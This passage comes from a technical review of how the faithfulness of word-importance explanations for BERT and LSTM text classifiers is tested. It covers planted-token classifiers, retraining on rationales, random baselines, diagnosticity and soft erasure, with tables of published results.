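Retraining also changes what the test measures. The deployed classifier is used only in the first step, so the result describes how well a method works for a type of network on a dataset. A clinician can't use it to check whether the highlights on a particular patient's notes are right. Testing one method on one dataset takes about 45 retrained models, five at each of nine masking levels.

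### Planting words that decide the label

All these tests have to infer which words matter. Bastings and colleagues avoid the problem by building classifiers for which they know the answer. They add new tokens to the vocabulary and insert them into extra training texts, where they alone determine the label. The planted signals come in three types:

- **Single token:** one new token means positive and another means negative.
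- **Token in context:** these tokens count only if a third new token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The extra texts enlarge each dataset by 20%. To confirm that a classifier learned the signal, the researchers test it on texts that all contain one. BERT was at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while classifiers trained without the extra texts were 50% accurate. The classifier must therefore be using the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

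The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, counting the top token for the single-token signal and the top two for the others. The figures for IG with the mask token and for the mean gradient use logits.

| Ranking | SST, single | SST, context | SST, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
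| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| InputXGrad, sum | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| IG, sum, all-zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| IG, sum, mask token as reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, best setting for SST | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce 768 numbers to one. Comparing them gives the clearest evidence that this choice matters for BERT. On Wikipedia comments with a single planted token, the norm ranked that token first on average, and the mean ranked it 48th.

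InputXGrad's 0.29 also shows that beating a random ranking can mean little. An average SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put the planted one first about 5% of the time. InputXGrad does so roughly six times as often, but in most sentences it still fails to rank the only word that matters first.

With LSTMs, the order is nearly reversed. InputXGrad always found the planted token when there was only one, while the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. A method that did well on an easy signal could still do poorly on a harder one. On IMDB, InputXGrad's score fell from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context.

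Madsen and colleagues consider planted words the most valid of the earlier tests, but object that a network may behave very differently on texts that contain such a signal. The test also favours norms in one respect, because the planted token alone determines the label, so a norm is not penalised for ignoring the direction of a word's effect. Each result comes from a single trained classifier, and none covers attention scores or DeepLift.

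### Training a second classifier on the rationale

One test does cover all five methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras took the top-ranked tokens from each text, discarded the rest, and trained a second BERT on these rationales alone. Jain and colleagues call this design FRESH. The second classifier is used to fragments, so broken text is no longer a problem. These are its F1 scores on the six review datasets, averaged over five runs:

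| Dataset and share of tokens kept | Full text | Attention | Scaled attention | InputXGrad | IG | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 90.1 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| IMDB, 2% | 91.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 87.2 |
| Yelp, 10% | 96.9 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 93.6 |
| Digital music, 20% | 70.6 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 51.9 | 65.8 (suspect) | 65.8 |
| Pantry goods, 20% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 67.3 | 48.6 | 48.7 | 67.2 |
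| Musical instruments, 20% | 71.5 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 45.6 | 48.6 | 69.7 |

Scaled attention again performs best, so its advantage does not depend entirely on testing a classifier on text with deleted words when it was not trained on such text. Surprisingly, about five tokens per IMDB review chosen by DeepLift are enough for an F1 score of 87.2, only 3.9 points below the score with the full text. Yet when the first classifier gets the same share of tokens, DeepLift's sufficiency is 0.37, compared with 0.36 for random tokens.

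The IG figure for digital music is suspect because its mean and standard deviation are identical to DeepLift's, and so is the calibration error reported beside it. Including the tests on other kinds of text, 5 of the 18 IG entries exactly match those in another column. In a companion table for rationales made of one continuous stretch of text, all 18 do. These are probably copying errors. IG's 59.7 on IMDB is not a duplicate, and it is close to InputXGrad's 59.8.

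The errors undermine one of the paper's conclusions. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that IG does far better with continuous stretches of text, rising from 59.7 to 82.5 on IMDB, but 82.5 is DeepLift's figure. InputXGrad's entries are not copies, and they rise from 59.8 to 62.7 on IMDB and from 70.5 to 81.8 on Yelp.

DeepLift's result also makes it even less likely that its code was nearly equivalent to InputXGrad on BERT. The two have similar sufficiency on IMDB, but they differ by 27 points here, so they must choose very different words.

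A rationale can be useless to one classifier and excellent for another. Perhaps DeepLift picks informative words, but the first classifier can't make sense of five words without their context. With five-word rationales, all five methods have a sufficiency between 0.37 and 0.42 on IMDB, so the erasure test barely separates them. A long review also repeats its verdict, which would explain why removing DeepLift's five words changes little.

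Alternatively, the choice of words may reveal the class that the first classifier predicted, because each method selects words to explain that class. If a method selected commas from reviews the first classifier labels positive and full stops from those it labels negative, a second classifier trained on those selections would match the first one's predictions perfectly, even if the first ignored punctuation.

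Training a second classifier on the rationales measures how much information about the label the selected tokens contain, including information conveyed by which tokens were selected, but not whether the first classifier used them. A useful control would be to select tokens that explain a randomly chosen class. If the second classifier still did well, the words themselves would have to be informative. A second classifier trained on random tokens would also help, but Chrysostomou and Aletras don't report one.

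Methods with good erasure scores were expected to produce good second classifiers, and this was checked with rank correlations across the methods. For sufficiency, the correlation was 0.97 on SST but −0.11 on digital music. Only 4 of 36 correlations were statistically significant. But with five methods, a correlation must be about 0.9 to be significant, so the small number of significant results is weak evidence that the tests are unrelated.

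Zhao and colleagues found the same conflict on news topics, where DeepLift's sufficiency was below random but a classifier trained on its tokens was about as good as one trained on scaled attention's. They then measured how often the second classifier's predictions matched the first one's, rather than the correct labels. On later Yelp reviews, the predictions matched about 80% of the time with DeepLift's tokens and 55% with InputXGrad's.

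They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. That may be right, but their check can't establish it. Matching the first classifier's predictions is closer to the goal than matching the correct labels, but the commas and full stops would also pass this check.

### Conflicts that better measurement cannot remove

Some disagreement between tests would remain even if classifiers handled broken text perfectly. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict also covers a third criterion, infidelity, which can conflict with either of them. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the size of changes in the output:

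$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\phi\cdot I-\big(s(x)-s(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance scores, $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's output for the predicted class. Lower values of the metric are better.

Suppose that removing word A lowers the output by 0.30 and removing word B lowers it by 0.25. The table compares two invented explanations, with infidelity averaged over removing either word and comprehensiveness measured on the top word:

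| | Score for A | Score for B | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.0016 | 0.25 |
| Explanation 2 | 3 | 2 | 5.18 | 0.30 |

Explanation 1 predicts the changes well but ranks the words in the wrong order, while Explanation 2 ranks them correctly but gives them absurd scores. Accurate prediction and correct ranking are both reasonable criteria. IG's completeness axiom concerns the size of the scores, so it would matter more in a test like infidelity than in tests that use only the ranking.

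Shanklin and colleagues sort eight criteria into three groups. The first group requires that the scores predict changes in the output. The second requires that changing the selected features changes the output. The third requires either that the selected features support the prediction by themselves or that changes to the other features do not matter. Retraining tests fall outside this scheme because they change the model as well as the input.

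A single planted token meets all three criteria because it is enough to determine the label and nothing else can replace it. That makes planted tokens a clean test, but they don't cover repeated evidence, where a token can meet some criteria but not others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims. In their lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason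 in the notice. If the credit use had been recorded wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

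## How to read the random baseline

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested each of their six review classifiers on two other kinds of review. The explanation methods scored higher on comprehensiveness for the unfamiliar reviews than for the familiar ones in 41 of 60 comparisons. Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected the explanations to get worse, because classifiers usually do on text unlike their training data. But random rankings also scored higher in 10 of 12 cases, and a random ranking can't have become more faithful. The methods' lead over random grew in only 21 of the 60 comparisons.

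The table shows DeepLift's comprehensiveness and scaled attention's sufficiency for the classifier trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. It also gives a random ranking's score on each metric for the same texts.

| Texts | DeepLift | Random | Gap | Scaled attention | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
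| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

DeepLift's score on film reviews rises by exactly as much as that of random rankings, so its lead over random is unchanged. Scaled attention's score rises sharply on SST, but its lead over random shrinks by half. On IMDB, its lead nearly doubles even though its score hardly changes.

Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats a random ranking. Scaled attention beats random in all 24 of their out-of-domain comparisons, while DeepLift falls below it in 8. They also suggest that a larger deviation from random means a more faithful explanation. That is reasonable when comparing two methods on the same classifier and texts, but risky across datasets, because the random score depends on several things unrelated to the method.

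### What changes the random score

One of these is how familiar the text is. The table shows the comprehensiveness of a random 20% of tokens:

| Classifier trained on | SST texts | IMDB texts | Yelp texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Yelp | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Each classifier is least sensitive to random deletions on its own kind of text. Normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose a classifier gives familiar texts an average probability of 0.95, unfamiliar ones 0.75, and the all-zero input 0.50. The null difference is then 0.45 for familiar texts and 0.25 for unfamiliar ones. Dividing the same fall of 0.05 by these values gives 0.11 for familiar texts and 0.20 for unfamiliar ones.

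Text length matters too, because the shortest rationale is 2% of an IMDB review, but in an SST sentence it is probably one whole token, or about 6% of the sentence. For these rationales, random comprehensiveness is 0.11 on SST and 0.05 on IMDB, each with the classifier trained on that dataset.

The classifier's default class can also raise the random score. When the Yelp classifier is given a random 2% of an SST sentence, sufficiency is 0.47, and keeping 20% raises it only to 0.49. Scaled attention gets 0.46 at 2%, so choosing the token carefully doesn't help. This would happen if the classifier labelled almost any short fragment negative. Nearly every sentence it labels negative would then score 1, and nearly every other sentence 0. About half of the SST sentences are negative, so the average would be close to 0.5 whichever words remained. Normalisation should correct for a default class,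 but it measures the default on an all-zero input, and the classifier may treat a short fragment differently.

Repeated evidence has opposite effects on the two tests. Take a text of 20 tokens and a random rationale of four. If three tokens matter, the chance that the rationale contains at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{17}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4}=1-\frac{2380}{4845}\approx 0.51$$

and the chance that it contains all three is 17/4845, or about 0.004. If the prediction either survives completely or collapses completely, the expected random scores are:

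| What the classifier relies on | Random sufficiency | Random comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive token | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three tokens, any one of which is enough | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Three tokens, all of them necessary | 0.004 | 0.51 |

A perfect ranking scores 1 in all six cells, but its margin over the random baseline ranges from 0.49 to nearly 1.

### Gap, ratio and win rate

Scaled attention's comprehensiveness is 0.39 on SST, where random rankings get 0.19, and 0.52 on musical instruments, where they get 0.26. The gap over random is larger on musical instruments (0.26 against 0.20), but the ratio to random is slightly higher on SST (2.05 against 2.00).

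Ratios are unstable when the random score is close to zero. On Yelp, removing the top 2% of tokens by scaled attention gives a comprehensiveness of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for random tokens. The ratio is 3, but because the scores are rounded, it could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3. A high random score limits how large the ratio can be. Random rankings get a sufficiency of 0.41 for the Yelp classifier on SST, so if the highest possible average is 0.8, no method can reach a ratio of 2.

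Gaps from the random baseline have a related problem, because the best possible score also varies between models and inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows, using toy models with known correct attributions, that a perfectly faithful explanation scores worse on a model that relies on more features. It proposes finding the best and worst scores that any ranking could get on each input, and placing the method's score between them. The search methods of Hase and colleagues could approximate the upper limit, and one could then report what fraction of the distance from random to the best known score a method covers.

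Gaps and ratios both use averages. The win rate instead counts how often a method beats a random ranking, and it can point the other way. In this invented example, each method explains ten texts:

| Method | Results against a random ranking | Mean gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wins nine times by 0.05, loses once by 0.60 | −0.015 | 90% |
| B | Wins three times by 0.60, loses seven times by 0.05 | 0.145 | 30% |

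Method B has the better mean gap, but a lower win rate than A. Someone who must rely on the explanation of a single prediction may care more about the win rate, though that prediction could be the one where A fails badly.

### Diagnosticity

The win rate is also the basis of a way to evaluate the tests themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, noticed that different tests of faithfulness often prefer different explanations. To decide which tests to trust, they proposed diagnosticity, the probability that a test $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

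$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Nobody knows which explanations of a real classifier are more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from attribution methods with random scores and assumed that the attribution method's explanation was very likely the more faithful one. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. For BERT, averaged over SST, IMDB and news topics, the attribution method's explanation scored better on comprehensiveness in 76.7% of pairs and on sufficiency in 73.6%. They recommend these two tests over the four others they tried.

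The worst of the six tests checks only whether the predicted label changes when the top token is removed. Its diagnosticity was 8.1% for BERT, far below the 50% a coin toss would give. It is this low because removing one token rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure.

### Soft erasure

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* uses diagnosticity to argue for soft erasure tests. Instead of keeping or deleting whole tokens, these tests damage every token's embedding to a degree that depends on its importance score $a_i$:

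$$x_i'=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones in which each entry is one with probability $q_i$. Multiplying a token's embedding by $e_i$ sets some of the embedding's numbers to zero. Soft sufficiency uses $q_i=a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact. Soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i=1-a_i$, so important tokens lose most of their content. For a token with a score of 0.9, about 691 of 768 numbers are kept in the soft sufficiency test and about 77 in the soft comprehensiveness test. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the ordinary (hard) tests.

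The experiments cover all five main methods on SST, news topics, medical trials and questions about a passage, using BERT or a close relative. The table gives the share of explanations that scored above a random one, averaged over the four datasets:

| Test | Attention | Scaled attention | InputXGrad | IG | DeepLift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
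| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.462 |

The soft tests score higher than the hard tests for every method. By dataset, the hard tests score higher only for sufficiency on news topics (0.385 against 0.294) and comprehensiveness on passage questions (0.434 against 0.406).

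Rationale length also affects the hard tests. On SST and news topics, their diagnosticity rises and then falls as the rationale gets longer, because a long random rationale contains enough of the evidence to be hard to beat. But the faithfulness scores keep rising, so the length with the highest score could be one at which the test distinguishes poorly between an attribution method and chance.

### Winning on average but not on most texts

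The hard-test results are difficult to reconcile with the earlier averages. On SST, scaled attention's mean comprehensiveness was about twice that of a random ranking, but in the hard tests it beats a random ranking on only 35% of texts. Of the 20 combinations of dataset and method, the method beats a random ranking more than half the time in three under hard comprehensiveness and in none under hard sufficiency.

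Both results could be right. The invented distributions below each produce a win rate of 35% and a mean gap of 0.20, which are roughly scaled attention's figures:

| Explanation | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed results | 35%, by 0.75 | None | 65%, by 0.10 |
| Many ties | 35%, by 0.60 | 50% | 15%, by 0.07 |

If the results were skewed, the method would do worse than random on most texts, but if there were many ties, it would beat random on 70% of the texts where the test gives the two different scores.

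Ties seem the likelier cause, though nobody has published the scores for individual texts that would confirm this. Clipping can produce ties. If neither deletion lowers the probability, both explanations get 0, and when the null difference is small, both may end up at the same limit. Chan and colleagues used the original formulas without clipping, where exact ties should be rare, and found much higher win rates on the same two datasets with the same kind of classifier. Their win rate for comprehensiveness on SST was 75%, while the five methods averaged 41% there. If the 75% also held among the texts without ties, about 46% of texts would have to be ties to bring the average down to 41%.

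A division by zero could have a similar effect. When the null difference is zero, the score is undefined, and in most programming languages any comparison with an undefined number counts as false, so the program would record a failure for the method. This can't be the whole explanation, because the soft tests use the same denominators. InputXGrad wins 66% of the soft comprehensiveness comparisons on news topics, so at most 34% of those texts can have undefined scores, but matching Chan and colleagues' win rate there would take ties on about 44% of them.

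The comparison with Chan and colleagues is also imperfect because they tested LIME, word omission, the plain gradient and IG, but not attention, scaled attention, InputXGrad or DeepLift. Some of the difference could therefore come from the methods. Counting wins, ties and losses separately, with and without clipping, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

If ties are the cause, the case for soft erasure is weaker. Randomly damaging every embedding should produce fewer exact ties, which alone would raise diagnosticity. A hard test in which the method beats the random baseline in 75% of untied cases would be more useful than a soft test with no ties in which it does so in 53%.

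### Judging a test by the methods it should judge

Diagnosticity is also circular, because it assumes that attribution methods are more faithful than random scores, and researchers use the tests to find out whether they are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and allow the assumption to fail for a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. They prove that the resulting error in diagnosticity is at most $\varepsilon$, and argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small because attribution methods use information from the classifier.

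That argument is not very convincing for BERT, where DeepLift has sometimes scored below random and InputXGrad has often been close to it. Suppose a test picks the more faithful of two explanations with probability $a$, whichever it is, and there are no ties. The measured diagnosticity is then

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

The diagnosticity of 0.394 for hard comprehensiveness could mean that the attribution methods are always more faithful than random and the test is right only 39.4% of the time, or that the test is right 90% of the time and the random explanation is more faithful in 63% of pairs. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the test is inaccurate or the methods are unfaithful. A test that always rated attribution methods above random explanations would get a perfect score, however unfaithful the methods were.

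One way to check a faithfulness test is to construct pairs of explanations where it is known which one is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for explanations that language models write in words. They edited the facts stored in a model to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it was edited to identify her as a researcher and the other because it was edited to identify her as a lawyer. An explanation that is faithful to one version is therefore unfaithful to the other. Each of the seven tests they tried often failed to beat a random baseline on such pairs.

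For token rankings, the classifiers with planted words could serve the same purpose. A good test should score a ranking that puts the planted word first higher than one that puts it last. This check would require no assumptions about attribution methods.

### Whether soft erasure rewards large scores

Another problem with the soft tests is that their formulas give a perfect score to an explanation that assigns 1 to every token and so doesn't rank them at all. The soft sufficiency test then keeps every number in every embedding, so the classifier receives the original text and the test score is 1. The soft comprehensiveness test sets every number to zero, which produces the same input that defines the null difference, so the test score is again 1.

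The comparison with the random baseline depends on the size of the importance scores as well as their order. Attention weights add up to 1 over the text, so in a text of 20 tokens they average 0.05. InputXGrad can give negative scores, which have to be rescaled before they can serve as probabilities, and the paper doesn't describe how this is done. It also doesn't give the range of the random scores, which affects the comparison too.

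The paper's example of a news story about softball fits this concern. IG gets 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 for soft sufficiency, but 0.186 and 0.016 on the hard tests, slightly below a random ranking. The paper describes IG's scores for this story as evenly distributed and presents the result as an advantage of the soft tests. But an explanation that gave every word nearly the same score, close to 1, would score as high on the soft tests whichever words the classifier used.

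The scale of the scores can't fully explain the results, because larger scores should help on both soft tests. On news topics, the five methods beat the random baseline in 64 to 66% of the soft comprehensiveness comparisons but only 28 to 30% of the soft sufficiency comparisons. These narrow ranges are also suspicious, since the five methods rank tokens very differently.

Soft comprehensiveness is just as uniform in the multilingual comparison by Zhao and Aletras. Its ratio to the random score, averaged over tasks and methods, is within 0.005 of 1.20 for all four English models, 1.10 for all four French models and 1.00 for all four Chinese models. The hard ratios for the French models range from 1.06 to 1.51. The soft result seems to depend on the dataset and hardly at all on the classifier or the ranking, so it is a poor guide for choosing a method.

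### What a sound comparison needs

Comparing explanations with random ones is an established practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists significance tests against random or naive explanations and cites 15 papers on them. But most of the BERT comparisons report only averages.

The number of random rankings needed depends on the claim. If scores for individual SST sentences have a standard deviation of 0.35, one random ranking per sentence is enough to estimate the average over 1,821 test sentences to within about 0.016. But a single random ranking is almost useless for judging a single explanation, because it may happen to put the decisive word near the top.

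The comparison should also be paired, which means subtracting the random score from the method's score on the same text. Texts differ greatly in how easily their predictions change, and pairing removes much of that variation. In the SST example, the gap between two unpaired averages would have an uncertainty of about 0.023. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, pairing reduces this to about 0.011. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests paired gaps on 30 time series. The attribution method is clearly better than random on average, but individual series can differ greatly from the average, so even a significant result is weak evidence about a particular forecast.

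Random rationales need to be the same length as the method's rationales, and their tokens should come from the same pool. If a program excludes special tokens from the attention ranking but not from the random one, some of the random picks are wasted on them. Averages should come with intervals that account for variation across training runs as well as texts. Five methods, six datasets and two tests make 60 comparisons, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level even if no method differed from random.

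Many random draws require many runs of the classifier. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes a comparison that requires fewer, between a ranking and its exact reverse. A large difference suggests that most random rankings would score between the two. However, the reverse of a signed ranking begins with the words that most oppose the prediction, while the reverse of an attention ranking begins with words that received little attention. Signed methods could therefore show a larger difference for reasons unrelated to how well they choose their top words.

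### The ICE framework

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, put several of these requirements into practice. For each text, they keep the method's top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the classifier's prediction survives, using a normalised score much like sufficiency. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size, or 100 for BERT. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats. The effect size is the method's lead over the average random set, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. With $M$ random sets, the p-value is

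$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random sets that score at least as well}}{M+1}$$

In one example, attention picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a short film review and beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. The other four sets do at least as well, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, which is weaker evidence than the win rate suggests.

They also vary how they take words out. One option is deletion. The other replaces the missing tokens with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away a label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts per dataset. These models answer a prompt and are not fine-tuned classifiers. Here are some of the win rates for attention, averaged over texts:

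| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same rankings look excellent under deletion and worse than random under replacement. This is an extreme case, as the median difference between deletion and replacement on the datasets of short texts was only 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting a result more when the two agree.

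With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call explanations with win rates below 50% anti-faithful. In one case, the gradient ranked "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and lost to every random set. But nine of the 18 win rates are between 45 and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's published intervals for five other combinations extend 2 to 6 points in each direction, so many of these nine are probably indistinguishable from 50%.

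Their results for BERT are more relevant to fine-tuned classifiers. The table gives each ranking's sufficiency and the share of texts on which it beats random sets significantly:

| Ranking | SST, sufficiency | SST, significant | IMDB, sufficiency | IMDB, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.398 | 0% | 0.385 | 33.2% |
| Plain gradient | 0.394 | 0% | 0.519 | 57.4% |
| IG | 0.492 | 0% | 0.149 | 0% |
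| LIME | 0.617 | 11.4% | 0.182 | 0% |

Every entry is 0% on three other datasets. Attention does better than Integrated Gradients on IMDB, which agrees with the Sheffield results from a different research group. The test did not include scaled attention, InputXGrad or DeepLift.

The zeros may be only weak evidence against the methods. If an SST sentence has one decisive word, about a fifth of random sets contain it, so even a perfect ranking has a p-value of about 0.2. The correction for multiple testing makes significance even harder to reach. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty applied their stated correction to all 500 BERT texts at once, a group of $k$ texts could count as significant only if each had a p-value of at most $0.10\times k/500$. Such a group would need at least 50 texts, so a method could beat all 100 random sets on 49 texts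 and still get 0%. Results between 0 and 10% would also be impossible, and their three non-zero figures are indeed all above 10%. A test of the average gap over all 500 texts would be far more sensitive.

### What it means to beat random, or to lose

A random ranking is a weak baseline because it uses no information about the classifier or language. On film reviews, a program that ranked adjectives first would probably beat it without using the classifier at all.

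A random baseline can't show whether a method has found words that matter for the particular classifier being explained or words that matter for the task in general. A stricter baseline would be the ranking that the same method produces for a different classifier trained on the same task. If that ranking does as well on the erasure tests, the method has found words that matter for the task in general, and its success reveals little about the classifier being explained.

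If a method reliably scores worse than random, the words it highlights affect the output less than words picked at random, so a developer shouldn't use them to find the cause of a wrong prediction. On pantry reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness is 0.15, against 0.20 for random. These scores come from more than 20,000 texts, so chance differences between texts are very unlikely to explain the gap, though another training run might still give a different result.

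A method can lose to the random baseline for several reasons. It may rank punctuation highest, or its top tokens may repeat one another. On an abstract about the drug aliskiren, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens included "aliskiren", "from" and "in" several times each. A random selection was more varied and had slightly higher comprehensiveness, 0.853 against 0.813.

A method may also lose to the random baseline at only one rationale length. On SST, attention loses to random rankings in comprehensiveness at 2% of tokens but beats them by 0.34 to 0.22 at 20%. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar reversal for GPT-2 on German texts. Attention's win rate rose from 47% with 10% of the tokens to 67% with 50%, while the gradient's fell from 55% to 42%.
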